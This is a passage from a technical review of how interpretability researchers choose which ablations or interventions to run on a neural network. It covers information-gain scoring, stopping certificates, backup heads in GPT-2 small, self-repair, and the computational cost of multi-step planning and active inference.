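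Confirmation-first picks the experiment for which the currently favoured explanation's prediction is furthest from the average prediction of its rivals. This resembles the common practice of forming a preferred explanation and then testing it. Averaging the rivals' predictions can make this method overlook useful experiments. If the favourite predicts no change, one rival predicts a rise of one and an equally likely rival predicts a fall of one, the rivals' average is also zero, so the experiment scores zero even though it would separate all three explanations.

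Guo also ran a test on logistic regression models (simple linear classifiers) that read handwritten digits, after planting two shortcuts in the data. The six hypotheses differed in how strongly a model relied on the digit and on each shortcut. The seven experiments removed, flipped or randomised a shortcut in the test data, or shuffled the image features. After one experiment, choosing by information gain identified the right hypothesis in 93% of cases, compared with 89% for variance, 83% for random choice and 81% for confirmation-first. A rule that picked the experiment with the highest expected accuracy for the classifier reached 62%. Information gain and variance both reached 100% after two experiments, and the difference between them over the whole budget was not statistically clear. The experiments changed the inputs of a very simple model, so the results provide little evidence about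 circuits.

Variance is much quicker to compute than information gain. With 100 hypotheses and 200 experiments, scoring the menu by variance took 10 microseconds, while a numerical approximation of information gain took 58 milliseconds. Both are fast enough for a researcher who scores the menu once per run, but the difference would matter more to a planner that has to score the menu for thousands of imagined results.

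The simple formula requires equal noise across hypotheses and experiments. When Guo let the noise vary moderately, the variance score and the exact Box–Hill score agreed on the best experiment 81% of the time. When the noise varied strongly, they agreed only 26% of the time. Noise could easily vary this strongly among ablations of very different sizes.

### Stopping when the survivors agree

*Certifying Interventional Agreement Among Observationally Equivalent Causal Models* (Khanzadeh, Platnick and colleagues, 2026) describes a method, Interventional Separation Selection, that doesn't use probabilities. It starts with every candidate explanation that fits the existing observations. It then finds an intervention for which at least two candidates predict different results, runs it, and discards the candidates that predicted the wrong result. By default, it chooses the qualifying intervention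 that departs least from what the researcher originally observed. The researcher sets a limit, *R*, on this departure, and the method stops when no intervention within the limit separates any two remaining candidates.

Several candidates may remain at that point, but they all make the same predictions within the limit. If the true explanation was on the original list, it is among the survivors, because accurate results never eliminate it. Every survivor therefore correctly predicts the network's response to every permitted intervention, including those nobody ran. Khanzadeh and colleagues call this guarantee a certificate. It depends only on the stopping rule, so the researcher may choose interventions in any way that keeps separating survivors.

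When results are exact and the list of candidates is finite, the rule stops at the same point as one-step choice would, because an intervention's expected gain is zero exactly when all the remaining candidates predict the same result. The researcher has to check the whole list, though. If a program keeps only a random sample of the candidates, the calculated gain may be zero because the sampled candidates agree, even if others on the list would predict a different result.

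Khanzadeh and colleagues also prove a lower limit on the number of runs. Suppose the candidates fall into *C* classes, where candidates in the same class make identical predictions for every permitted intervention. Since *k* yes-or-no results can come out in at most $2^k$ ways, telling the classes apart takes at least $\lceil\log_2 C\rceil$ runs in the worst case. The eight-feature case has eight possible carriers, so the limit is three runs, and no policy with yes-or-no results can improve on the joint ablations.

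When an intervention may change any number of components at once, deciding whether any intervention within the cost limit can separate two candidates is NP-complete, so no known method is fast in every case. Capping the number of components changed in one run makes it practical to check every available intervention.

### Coloured digits

The experiments used small, purpose-built image networks. Each image shows three handwritten digits from the standard MNIST collection, each in a colour between green and red. The first digit is a pointer. If it is below 5, the network has to report whether the left digit is 5 or more, and otherwise whether the right digit is. In the images available for observation, large digits are reddish and small ones greenish, so a network gives the same answers whether it uses shape or colour. Ordinary convolutional networks trained on 60,000 such images made no errors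 on new images of the same kind. But when Khanzadeh and colleagues edited a single digit, the networks' answers differed from the shape-based labels 26% of the time.

In the audited networks, each digit passes through its own small convolutional network that ends in one unit. The candidates differ in how that unit responds to shape and colour. Most of the interventions recolour a digit in the image or swap it for one of the other size. A second menu also includes overwriting internal units, which is what "intervention" means in work on language models.

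When colours vary continuously, there are infinitely many candidates, so the method uses integer programming, an exact optimisation technique, to find the highest and lowest outputs that any survivor predicts for an intervention. It treats survivors as agreeing when their predicted output probabilities differ by at most 0.05. With a cost limit of 0.5 and image edits only, it needed an average of 13.6 interventions per image, out of about 212 permitted. The average was 7.6 for networks trained on images where colour always matched size, and 21.1 for networks trained on images where half the digits had random colours. Doubling the cost limit raised the overall average to 37.6, out of 757 permitted.

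Khanzadeh and colleagues could check the certificates by running every permitted intervention. For the 96% of images where the true explanation was among the candidates, all the certificates were correct. For the remaining images, 12% of the certificates were wrong.

A simpler version of the task allows only pure red and pure green. This leaves 64 candidates, four for each digit, so the lower limit is six runs. With image edits that change at most two things at once, the method never needed more than six. The appendix compares ways of choosing the next intervention in this version, counting the total number of variables changed per image:

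| Rule for choosing | Image edits, up to 2 changes | Edits and overwritten units, up to 2 changes | Edits and overwritten units, up to 3 changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheapest that separates survivors | 8.6 | 9.0 | 9.0 |
| Most information per unit of cost | 8.6 | 9.0 | 9.0 |
| Random among those that separate survivors | 11.3 | 12.0 | 17.0 |
| Random from the whole menu | 25.9 | 95.3 | 110.0 |
| Minimum if the answer were known | 7.0 | 7.4 | 7.3 |

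The first two rules take the same total effort, partly because the one that picks the least demanding intervention first breaks ties in favour of the most even split. Most of the reduction in effort comes from avoiding interventions for which all remaining candidates predict the same result. Choosing at random from all available interventions works much worse once these include interventions on overwritten units, because most of the added interventions don't distinguish between any of the candidates.

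The last row shows how many changes it takes to rule out every rival when the right explanation is already known. No method can certify the result with fewer, however far ahead it plans. With image edits, planning could therefore save at most 1.6 of the 8.6 changes, or less than a fifth. That saving is small, but the task had 64 candidates and very clean results.

### A network that bypasses the assumed unit

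Khanzadeh and colleagues also built networks that matched none of the candidates. In these networks, a unit appears to encode the pointer digit, but the output depends on a separate pathway that uses the same digit. Overwriting the unit changes nothing, although every candidate predicts that it can change which digit matters.

With image edits alone, the certificates were still correct, because the candidates could describe how these networks respond to edited images. Adding interventions on the pointer's unit led to wrong certificates, in 97% of runs for the version with continuous colours and a cost limit of 1. All the candidates gave the unit the same role, so nothing in the method called for testing it.

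The false assumption can also lead the method to wrong conclusions about other parts of the network. In one run, the simpler version overwrote the pointer's unit to make the network use the left digit, but the network kept using the right one. The method treated the unchanged answer as evidence about the left digit and certified a wrong account of how the network reads it.

This is again the problem of the missing hypothesis, and choosing by information gain would not have avoided it. To catch such errors, Khanzadeh and colleagues follow the search with random interventions from the unused part of the menu. Twenty of these checks exposed 69% of the wrong certificates in the version with continuous colours and 93% in the simpler version with up to two changes. In 97% of runs in both versions, choosing at random from the start revealed that no candidate fitted, but it takes a great many interventions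 when the list of candidates is sound.

The number of checks needed depends on how often the surviving explanation is wrong. To have probability $1-\beta$ of catching an explanation that fails on a fraction $\rho$ of the permitted interventions, a researcher needs about $\ln(1/\beta)/\rho$ random checks. Twenty checks give a 95% chance of catching an explanation that fails on 15% of interventions. An explanation that fails on 5% would pass all twenty about a third of the time, and a 95% chance of catching it requires about sixty.

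## When one-step choice goes wrong

One-step choice can fail because the available interventions don't include the one that would answer the question, or because the score leaves out a run's value in making later runs more useful. These problems are easy to confuse because both produce a series of runs that yield little information. Planning further ahead can make up for a poor score, but not for a missing intervention.

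### When either of two components is enough

Suppose components A and B both write the right name to the output, and either one is enough. Ablating either one alone leaves the score unchanged because the other still works, but a researcher would see the same results if neither component mattered.

| What the behaviour needs | Ablate A | Ablate B | Ablate both | Restore A on the altered prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
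| Neither | No change | No change | No change | No change |
| A or B | No change | No change | Score drops | Score recovers |
| A and B | Score drops | Score drops | Score drops | No change |

If the first two rows are equally likely and the third is ruled out, each single ablation has an expected gain of zero and the joint ablation has a gain of one bit. One-step choice therefore picks the joint ablation immediately if it is available. If it isn't, no sequence of single ablations will reveal the pair, regardless of its length or the planning horizon, because each run starts from the unchanged network.

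Larger groups of redundant components need larger joint interventions. If any one of three components is enough to produce a behavior, ablating two of them won't change it. A researcher therefore can't detect redundancy among more components than the largest available intervention ablates at once.

Larger sets can also make the search shorter. Suppose that one of the 45 pairs among ten features is redundant, and each pair is equally likely. Ablating a single pair gives 0.15 bits of information. Ablating seven features together covers 21 of the 45 pairs and gives almost a full bit, so one-step choice would start with a set of seven. On a real network, ablating that many features might lower the score for reasons unrelated to redundancy.

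The last column of the table shows denoising, Heimersheim and Nanda's term for a method that can find both components without ablating them together. The researcher runs the model on the altered prompt and restores one component's activation from the original prompt. The altered prompt has already disabled both A and B, so restoring either brings back the right answer. Denoising misses components that only work together, but ordinary ablation finds those easily.

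Circuit-finding algorithms that only ablate tend to find just one of two redundant components. In a toy transformer where either of two heads was enough, *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* found that ACDC removed the first head it tested and kept the other. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, therefore ran three such algorithms on GPT-2 small, both ablating and restoring edges. They labelled an edge OR if only restoring found it, AND if only ablating found it, and ADDER if both did. Removing one edge of an OR group barely changed the output, as expected. On the Mary-and-John task, the OR groups almost always joined heads with the same function, while the AND groups usually joined heads with different functions.

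These labels are reliable only if the two searches return circuits of about the same size. If one circuit is much larger, an edge that contributes independently may appear only in that circuit and get the wrong label. Running both searches still takes far less computation than trying every combination of edges.

### The backup heads in GPT-2 small

Wang and colleagues found this kind of redundancy in the Mary-and-John circuit. They had identified the three name mover heads by path patching, which changes what a head sends directly to the output and blocks its influence through other heads. To check for missed copies, they ablated all three together, and the score fell by only 5%.

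Wang and colleagues then repeated the path patching with the three heads still ablated, and other heads now had a large direct effect on the output. They called the eight strongest of these heads "backup name movers". In the unablated model, four of the eight behave much like name movers, two attend equally to both names, and the other two tend to copy the repeated name. Wang and colleagues suggested that the backups might result from dropout, a training technique that switches off parts of the network at random, but they did not test this.

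Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, measured the same effect in more detail. On their prompts, removing the three name movers reduced the difference between the two names' logits from 2.57 to 2.29, while the combined direct contribution of the eight backups rose from 0.57 to 1.68. When Gong and colleagues removed the name movers but held the backups at their usual outputs, the difference fell by a further 0.57, so the backups' response accounts for much of the recovery. Removing all eleven heads together did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their separate effects.

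Restoring heads one at a time could easily miss backups like these, because the restored activation comes from a run on the original prompt, when the name movers were working and the backups contributed little. Restoring works best when two components are both fully active in that run.

The backups are also why a circuit can reproduce a model's behaviour and still be incomplete. Wang and colleagues proposed a stricter test, in which the circuit and the full model must respond the same way when any subset of the circuit is removed. A circuit of 26 heads has about 67 million subsets. Removing random subsets or whole classes of heads gave similar results in the circuit and the model. But a greedy search that built subsets one head at a time found some for which the two differed by up to 3.09 logits, or 87% of the original score.

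One-step search can find revealing joint interventions as long as ablating each additional head has some effect. It has no guidance when two components fully compensate for each other, because ablating either one alone has no effect.

### Finding a backup without trying every pair

Gong and colleagues turned Wang and colleagues' second experiment into a general procedure. It starts with a set of components already known to matter, such as the three name movers. For each remaining component, the researcher measures the effect of ablating it, once in the intact network and once with the known set removed. The components whose effect grows most are the most likely backups.

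For GPT-2 small this takes 284 runs per prompt: two for each of the 141 remaining heads, plus one with nothing ablated and one with only the name movers ablated. The number of runs grows linearly with the number of components, whereas the number of pairs grows quadratically. The comparison also detects interactions with any combination of the name movers, without a separate test for each.

Gong and colleagues measured how often their method ranks a documented backup head above another head, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is a perfect ranking. Their method scored 0.94. The best method that used only the intact network, a corrected form of attribution patching, scored 0.67. When they instead removed other sets of three heads whose removal did similar damage, their method's score fell to about 0.40, so it isn't just finding heads that matter whenever the network is disturbed.

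They also prove that a perfectly dormant backup can have the same activation, gradient and single-ablation effect in the intact network as an irrelevant component, in which case no score based on those three can distinguish them. The documented backups already contributed 0.57 logits before anyone removed the name movers, so they were not perfectly dormant, and a shortlist based on single effects might include some of them.

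The procedure needs a known set to start from. Neither A nor B shows an effect alone, so a researcher would have no reason to remove either first. The researcher would have to find a starting set through larger joint ablations or restorations from an altered prompt.

Evidence beyond GPT-2 small is weaker. In twelve tests covering four kinds of mechanism, agreement between the ranking and separately measured repair averaged only 0.12, where 1 is perfect agreement. In eight other models, Gong and colleagues also tried to complete circuits of induction heads, which continue a repeated sequence. The heads they selected did better than randomly chosen heads in all eight, but better than the next-strongest induction heads in only five.

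### How often to expect hidden backups

Self-repair is the tendency of the rest of a network to compensate for an ablated part. The amount of self-repair in a network affects how many joint interventions to consider and how much prior probability to give to hypotheses in which one part backs up another.

*When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues, 2026) measured how much the rest of the network compensates for ablated heads, using Mary-and-John sentences in six Pythia models. The study ablated the heads that retrieve the right name and compared the models at the point where this had removed 0.5 logits of direct contribution. The rest of the network made up the whole loss in the 410-million-parameter model, but about 0.38 logits of the loss remained in the 12-billion-parameter model.

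Much of the difference comes from copy-suppression heads, which lower the score of the name the model is about to predict. When the retrieval heads stop working, the suppression heads have less to act on, so they subtract less and the score partly recovers. They normally subtract about 1.1 logits in the smallest model but only 0.2 in the largest, so the largest model's score can recover little this way. Other attention heads also offset less of the damage in the larger models.

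These results suggest that, on this task, ablating a single component understates its importance less in larger models. But Gupta and colleagues measured net repair, which can be small because helpful and harmful responses offset each other. At every model size, they found individual heads whose responses still protected the answer, so a large model with little net repair may still have backups.

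Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue in *Every Ablation Is a Dose* that researchers have confused relaxed suppression with a spare component taking over. They studied how four instruction-tuned models with 7 to 9 billion parameters judge statements true or false. In each model, one or two neurons accounted for more than half of the total effect. They gradually weakened the signal in these neurons and measured how the contributions of other components changed.

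Of the 81 components Ahmad and colleagues tested, 68 responded roughly linearly as the signal weakened. A backup that switches on when the signal is lost would stay flat and then rise. Most of the 68 increased their support for the right answer as the signal weakened, often after opposing it in the normal run. In GPT-2 small, seven of the ten heads that the method could reach on the Mary-and-John task showed the same pattern. Ahmad and colleagues conclude that ablation reduces opposition that was already there.

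The straight line is good evidence against a sharp threshold on this task, although other smooth curves might fit nearly as well. The weights also partly predict which components will respond, which may be more useful for choosing interventions. The alignment between what the key neurons write and what another component reads had a rank correlation of 0.73 with the strength of that component's response. A researcher could use these alignment scores to choose which pairs to include as options. Joint runs are still necessary, because in the models with two key neurons, weakening both moved the other components more than weakening either alone. At low strengths, the joint effect exceeded the sum of the two separate effects.

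Some searches for backups have found nothing. *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (2026) removed the circuit it had identified for distinguishing living from non-living things, then ran the same gradient-based search on what was left. The search did not find another compact circuit that reproduced the behaviour to any meaningful degree in any of the four models. It could have missed a backup spread over many edges.

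The evidence is even thinner for features than for heads. *Exhaustive Circuit Mapping of a Single-Cell Foundation Model Reveals Massive Redundancy* (2026) reports joint ablations of 20 pairs of features from the same biological pathways, in a network trained on gene activity in cells. Ablating a pair together always had less effect than the sum of the two single ablations. Ablating a hidden pair together would have more effect than that sum, as it did for the eleven heads in GPT-2 small. So the features overlapped, but single ablations had already revealed their effects. Twenty related pairs from one model are too few to show that hidden pairs of features are rare, and a researcher with only 100 shortlisted features can still test all 4,950 pairs directly.

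### A run that shows where to test next

Wang and colleagues ablated all three name movers, and the result was useful largely because they learned from it what to look for next. Expected gain can leave out this kind of usefulness even when every necessary intervention is available.

In the same circuit, the signal that stops the model from repeating "John" could encode where the name first appeared or which name it was. Wang and colleagues found that GPT-2 small uses both, with position mattering more. Suppose that in another model the signal encodes only one of the two, each equally likely, and passes through exactly one of four equally likely features. The researcher wants to know only whether the signal encodes position.

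Patching the right feature from a prompt that differs only in position gives the answer. Patching a wrong feature gives a result unrelated to the question, which we assume is a fair coin flip, independent for each new prompt. A localising run is also available, which identifies the right feature but not what it encodes.

The localising run therefore has an expected gain of 0 bits about the question. A blind test of one feature hits the right one a quarter of the time and otherwise gives a coin flip, so its result matches the true answer with probability

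$$\tfrac14\cdot 1+\tfrac34\cdot\tfrac12=\tfrac58.$$

The entropy of a 5/8 chance is 0.954 bits, which leaves an expected gain of 0.046 bits. This gain is small but above zero, so one-step choice begins with a blind test.

For the second run, the localising run becomes worthwhile. It has a one-in-four chance of showing that the researcher has already tested the right feature, in which case the earlier result is the answer. This adds 0.20 bits on average, while testing another feature adds only 0.05. One-step choice therefore localises second and ends with 0.25 bits:

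| Two-run plan | Expected information about the question |
|---|---|
| Test two different features | 0.09 bits |
| Test one feature, then localise (one-step choice) | 0.25 bits |
| Localise and test one feature, both fixed in advance (best batch) | 0.25 bits |
| Localise, then test the feature it identifies | 1 bit |

Planning two steps ahead finds the best plan. The localising run scores 0 bits now, but its best follow-up scores 1 bit. The blind test scores 0.046 bits now and 0.204 from its best follow-up, for a total of only 0.25 bits.

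The batch and one-step choice reach the same total for different reasons. The batch includes the localising run but fixes the other test before that run's result is known. One-step choice can use each result to choose the next run, but it uses a run on a blind test before localising. Huan and Marzouk (2016), in *Sequential Bayesian optimal experimental design via approximate dynamic programming*, show that batch design and one-step choice both simplify the same problem, whose full solution accounts for both feedback and future effects.

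The guarantees for greedy selection do not apply here. They require that the value of a test never rises, but the value of testing the right feature rises from 0.046 bits to 1 bit after localising.

If the researcher can continue until the question is settled, the mistake matters much less. One-step choice finishes after two runs a quarter of the time, when its blind test hits the right feature, and after three runs otherwise. It averages 2.75 runs, compared with two for the better plan. With 100 features and a localising run that still identifies the right one, the averages are 2.99 and two, so the blind test wastes at most one run. With a strict limit of two runs, however, one-step choice yields only 0.01 bits on average from 100 features, while the better plan still yields the full bit.

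### Scoring the mechanism instead of the question

The researcher can often avoid the blind test without planning ahead by changing what the score measures. If each hypothesis specifies both what the signal encodes and which feature carries it, there are eight hypotheses and three bits of uncertainty. The localising run has an expected gain of 2 bits. A blind test has an expected gain of 0.25 bits, because its outcome has one bit of entropy and 0.75 bits of that is coin-flip noise. One-step choice now localises first, then tests the right feature to gain the last bit. It takes two runs, the same as the two-step plan.

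This works because finding the feature counts immediately under the wider target, but only after another run under the narrower one. Some researchers may already be doing this unintentionally, since anyone who lists whole circuits as hypotheses is scoring interventions by how much information they give about the mechanism.

But using a wider target also gives credit for information that is irrelevant to the original question. Suppose another available run identifies which of 16 features carries the tense of the verb, and that this has no bearing on the repeated name. This run gives 4 bits about the network as a whole, so one-step choice picks it first and the localising run second. With a budget of two runs, the researcher learns nothing about the original question, whereas testing blindly would have given 0.25 bits.

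Zhang, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Goal-Oriented Sequential Bayesian Experimental Design for Causal Learning*, discuss this trade-off for causal models in general. Learning the whole model and answering a specific question are equivalent targets if the model and the answer each determine the other. Otherwise, choosing interventions to learn the whole model can waste experiments. In their example with six variables, the goal is to predict how setting the third variable affects the fifth and sixth. Scoring interventions by what they reveal about the whole model favours intervening on the first and second variables, while scoring them by what they reveal about the prediction favours the third and second.

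Their method scores experiments only by what they reveal about the question, and it plans the whole sequence in advance. This avoids the irrelevant runs and the blind test. In tests on synthetic causal models and simulated gene networks, it did better than existing methods, especially when there were few experiments. They did not test it on the internals of neural networks.

A less demanding option is to score each run by how much it reveals about the question and the unknowns that determine how to test it. In the example, those unknowns include the location of the repeated-name signal but not the verb's tense, so the localising run still scores 2 bits and the tense run scores zero. However, the researcher has to judge which unknowns are relevant, which already requires some thought about later runs.

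Even a relevant unknown may not be worth resolving. Suppose the signal could pass through any of 1,000 features, and each joint ablation can halve the list, a gain of about one bit. Changing the prompt, meanwhile, gives the right answer to the question 90% of the time without locating the feature. A prompt change gains only 0.53 bits, so the halving runs rank higher on a score that counts information about location. An experimenter who follows that score may do ten of them before trying a prompt change. Three prompt changes and a majority vote would have answered the question with 97% reliability.

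The best choice also depends on how many runs are left. With one run left in the four-feature example, localising still ranks first under the wider score, although there will be no later run in which to use the result. The blind test would at least provide 0.046 bits, so the researcher should score the last run only on the information it gives about the question.

The wider target does not always make planning unnecessary, either. In the earlier invented case with four features and a budget of two ablations, the only goal was to identify the right feature, so there was nothing to add to the target. One-step choice still did worse than the best plan.

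## What exact planning costs

In the four-feature case, finding the better plan took a few lines of arithmetic. The same method works for any menu of interventions and any planning horizon, but the amount of arithmetic grows so quickly that planning can take more computation than the runs it would save.

### Working back from the last intervention

The method is dynamic programming, which Richard Bellman developed in the 1950s. Write $b$ for the belief state, so that $b(\theta)$ is the current probability of hypothesis $\theta$. Let $V_h(b)$ be the most information, in bits, that a researcher can expect to gain from $h$ further interventions starting from $b$. With no interventions left, $V_0(b)=0$. Otherwise

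$$V_h(b)=\max_a\Bigl[\mathrm{EIG}(a\mid b)+\sum_y p(y\mid b,a)\,V_{h-1}(b_{a,y})\Bigr].$$

The maximum is over the $n$ interventions $a$ on the menu, and the sum is over the $m$ possible outcomes $y$. $\mathrm{EIG}(a\mid b)$ is the expected information gain of $a$, calculated from the probabilities in $b$. The probability of an outcome is its average over the hypotheses, $p(y\mid b,a)=\sum_\theta b(\theta)\,p(y\mid\theta,a)$. Finally, $b_{a,y}$ is the belief state after running $a$ and seeing $y$, which Bayes' rule gives as

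$$b_{a,y}(\theta)=\frac{b(\theta)\,p(y\mid\theta,a)}{p(y\mid b,a)}.$$

The value of an intervention is its immediate gain plus the average value of the best continuation. When $h=1$ there is no continuation, so the formula reduces to one-step choice.

Huan and Marzouk's version of the recursion counts all the information at the end, as the divergence of the final belief state from the prior, and uses the earlier terms for the costs of the experiments. Because expected gains add up along a sequence, both versions rank policies the same way. A researcher can also include costs in the version above by subtracting a penalty from each gain. At 0.01 bits per forward pass, for example, an ablation on 30 prompts would need an expected gain of more than 0.3 bits to be worth running for its own information alone.

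The recursion is much quicker than comparing whole policies. With two possible outcomes and a horizon of three, an adaptive policy specifies seven choices: one for the first intervention, two for the second (one after each result) and four for the third. With 144 heads to choose from each time, there are $144^7$ policies, or about $1.3\times10^{15}$. But the best continuation after a drop in the score doesn't depend on what the researcher would have done if the score had stayed the same, so the recursion can optimise each continuation separately. This reduces the work to about 24 million branches.

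### Batches, sequences and branches

A branch is one possible sequence of interventions and their results. With $n$ interventions and $m$ outcomes, each step has $nm$ possibilities, so a plan of $H$ steps has $(nm)^H$ branches. In the four-feature case, with three interventions and two outcomes, planning two steps ahead required considering 36 branches, although clean results made many of them impossible.

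There are fewer batches to compare because the researcher sees no results until the whole batch is finished, so the order of interventions within it makes no difference. With $n$ possible interventions and $H$ in each batch, the number of batches without repeats is $n$ choose $H$.

Planning problems often involve a third number, $n^H$, which counts ordered sequences with repeats allowed. It is the right number when actions change the world in ways that depend on their order. For example, a robot in a maze may end up in a different place if it turns left then right than if it turns right then left. For a fixed set of ablations, $n^H$ counts the same experiment several times, because any three heads can be listed in six orders.

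The table gives all three counts, assuming two possible outcomes per intervention:

| Menu | Horizon | Batches | Ordered sequences | Adaptive branches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 144 heads of GPT-2 small | 2 | 10,296 | 20,736 | 82,944 |
| 144 heads of GPT-2 small | 3 | 487,344 | 2,985,984 | 23,887,872 |
| 144 heads of GPT-2 small | 4 | 17,178,876 | 429,981,696 | 6,879,707,136 |
| 144 heads and all pairs | 2 | 54,491,580 | 108,993,600 | 435,974,400 |
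| Shortlist of 50 features | 3 | 19,600 | 125,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Transcoder layer of 163,840 features | 2 | $1.3\times10^{10}$ | $2.7\times10^{10}$ | $1.1\times10^{11}$ |

Every count in the table must still be multiplied by the number of hypotheses, because each update and each expected gain sums over all of them. Scoring a batch or a fixed sequence exactly also requires covering every combination of results, such as the eight combinations for three interventions with two outcomes each.

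A batch of two ablations takes two runs, each with one head missing, while a joint ablation takes one run with both heads missing. There are 10,296 of each. A researcher who suspects redundancy needs to include joint ablations among the available interventions, which raises $n$ from 144 to 10,440. Planning two steps ahead then involves more branches than planning three steps ahead with single heads.

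The number of branches also depends on how many outcomes the researcher distinguishes. A logit difference is continuous, so recording only whether the score drops is a simplification. Sorting the results into ten ranges instead of two increases the number of branches for three steps among 144 heads 125-fold, to about 3 billion. The number of hypotheses has a milder effect because it multiplies the total only once. Treating every pair of heads as a hypothesis, instead of every single head, increases the work about 72-fold, while looking one step further ahead with two outcomes per head increases it 288-fold.

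The transcoder figure comes from a set of transcoders for Qwen-3, a family of open language models. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026) used these transcoders to study how the models prepare for words they have yet to write. Each transcoder covers one layer and has 163,840 features. Most are inactive on any one prompt, so the researcher can exclude them from the candidate interventions without losing any information. If 1,000 features remained, there would be a million ordered sequences of two instead of 27 billion.

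### Imagined runs and real ones

The planner works only with the experimenter's own model, which consists of the current probabilities and the table of predictions, so none of these counts refers to runs of the network. It looks up how likely each result is under each hypothesis and updates the probabilities as if that result had occurred. The experimenter runs the network only after the planner has chosen an intervention, once for each prompt.

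Planning and running the model use the same computers, so we can compare how much computation each takes. With one hypothesis per head, planning three steps ahead among the 144 heads takes about 3.4 billion operations. By the estimate used earlier for GPT-2 small, that is less than one forward pass on a short sentence. Planning four steps ahead takes about a trillion operations, or roughly 200 forward passes. Ablating every head once on that sentence would take less computation than that, and the researcher would no longer need to choose among them.

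Planning is easier to justify if each intervention has to be run on many prompts. Ablating all the heads on 100 prompts takes 14,400 forward passes, so planning that uses as much compute as 200 passes might be worthwhile if it makes most of those ablations unnecessary. But planning again after each result takes more compute each time.

Planning also looks better for larger networks, because each run takes more computation while the planner's arithmetic stays the same. Planning two steps ahead over a full Qwen-3 transcoder layer, with one hypothesis per feature, takes about $1.8\times10^{16}$ operations. A forward pass takes about two operations per parameter for each token, so on a 20-token prompt the planning is equivalent to roughly 30,000 passes of the 14-billion-parameter model, or 700,000 passes of the 0.6-billion-parameter one. A sweep of the layer would take 163,840 passes, so two-step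 planning takes less computation than a sweep for the larger model but more for the smaller one. Planning a third step would take the equivalent of about ten billion passes even of the larger model.

An exact planner can run out of memory before it runs out of time if it stores the belief state at the end of every branch. For three steps among 144 heads, those belief states would take about 27 gigabytes, at eight bytes per probability. A recursive program can avoid this by following one branch to its end, recording the value and going back, so that it keeps only one belief state for each level of the plan.

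### Expected free energy

Researchers have met the same growth in active inference, a theory of perception and action that developed out of work on the brain. An agent in this theory chooses actions by their expected free energy, a score that combines what the agent would learn with how well the likely outcomes match its preferences. Heins, Millidge and colleagues (2022), in *pymdp*, describe a Python library that computes the score in this form:

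$$G(\pi)=-\sum_{\tau=1}^{H}\Bigl(I_\tau(\pi)+\mathbb{E}\bigl[\log\tilde p(y_\tau)\bigr]\Bigr).$$

Here $\pi$ is a sequence of $H$ actions, $I_\tau(\pi)$ is the expected information gain at step $\tau$, and $y_\tau$ is the outcome at that step. The distribution $\tilde p$ gives high probability to the outcomes the agent prefers. The average $\mathbb{E}$ is over the outcomes the agent predicts, and lower values of $G$ are better.

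*Expected Free Energy-based Planning as Variational Inference* (Nuijten, van de Laar and de Vries, 2026) divides the score into three terms. Risk measures how far the expected states are from the preferred ones, ambiguity measures how unpredictable the observations are in those states, and novelty is the expected information about fixed but unknown parameters. A hypothesis about a circuit is also a fixed unknown, because it stays true or false throughout the experiment, so novelty corresponds to expected information gain in the rest of this discussion.

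An experimenter who only wants to know how a network works should have no preference between results. The preference term is then the same for every intervention, so minimising expected free energy means maximising information gain. A preference for one result can lead to a worse choice of intervention. Suppose the experimenter in the four-feature case could also ablate all four features together, and gave a drop in the score a preferred probability of 95%. With base-2 logarithms, the expected free energy is 0.32 for ablating features 1 and 2 and 0.07 for ablating all four. The experimenter would therefore choose to ablate all four, even though the score is certain to drop and the run would reveal nothing.

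In active inference, "policy" usually means a fixed sequence of actions. Nuijten and colleagues call this a plan and reserve "policy" for a rule that responds to the current state. In the standard approach, the agent lists every possible sequence, scores them all and picks among the best. *pymdp* builds this list by combining the available actions in every possible way, unless the user supplies a shorter list. With $n$ actions and a horizon of $H$, there are $n^H$ sequences to score.

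Adding up the gains in this way has another drawback for experiments on a network. Under Heins and colleagues' formula, the agent predicts its future beliefs from its actions alone, without updating on the results it might see along the way. This can work for an agent in a maze, whose position changes as it moves. But a hypothesis about a network doesn't change, so the agent would score every step from the same initial beliefs. In the four-feature case, ablating feature 1 twice would score 2 bits, even though there are only 1.75 bits of uncertainty and the second run would reveal nothing. The highest-scoring sequence would repeat the one-step choice at any horizon.

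A later version, called sophisticated inference, fixes this by updating the agent's beliefs after each imagined observation. This makes the search much larger, because it has to cover branches instead of sequences.

### Published costs

*On Efficient Computation in Active Inference* (Paul, Sajid and colleagues, 2023) compares how many calculations the two versions need. For $S$ possible states, $U$ actions and $T$ steps, the number grows as $S\times U^T$ when the agent lists fixed sequences and as $(S\times U)^T$ for sophisticated inference. In the paper's example, an agent with eight actions that plans 15 steps ahead has 35 trillion sequences to compare. With 100 states, fixed sequences take about $3.5\times10^{15}$ calculations and sophisticated inference takes about $3.5\times10^{43}$. The second formula has the same form as $(nm)^H$, with states in place of outcomes, because the plan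 branches at every state the agent might reach.

Champion, Bowman and Grześ (2021), in *Branching Time Active Inference*, measured the cost of listing sequences on an ordinary laptop with 16 gigabytes of memory. In their task, an agent with seven actions had to look far enough ahead to tell a good path from one that only started well:

| Steps ahead | Sequences | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 343 | Solved in 15 seconds |
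| 5 | 16,807 | Solved in about 20 minutes |
| 8 | 5,764,801 | Ran out of memory |

From three steps to five, the number of sequences grew 49-fold and the time grew 80-fold. The extra increase in time is roughly what one would expect, because the program also stores beliefs for every step of every sequence, and the sequences were longer. A program written for speed might take far less time, but even one a thousand times faster could plan only about three or four steps further in the same time, since each step multiplies the number of sequences by seven.

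Champion and colleagues solved the hardest version of the task in under a second without enumerating every sequence. They used a tree search that expands only promising paths, which is unusually effective on their task because most paths are obviously bad early on. *AXIOM*, a game-playing system from 2025, also avoids full enumeration, which is infeasible at longer horizons according to the system's description. It samples sequences instead.

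### Replacing the exponent with a table

Paul and colleagues also propose a method whose computation grows only in proportion to the horizon. It works backwards from the last step and stores the score of every action in every state at each step. In their example of 100 states, eight actions and 15 steps, the table has 12,000 entries. In simulations on grids with four possible moves, their agent planned 80 steps ahead, a horizon with about $10^{48}$ possible sequences, and did about as well as an established reinforcement-learning method.

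This works because different routes can lead to the same square. Once the agent knows the best way to continue from a square, it doesn't matter how it got there. The cost formula assumes that the agent can see which square it is on and, for simplicity, leaves out the ambiguity term.

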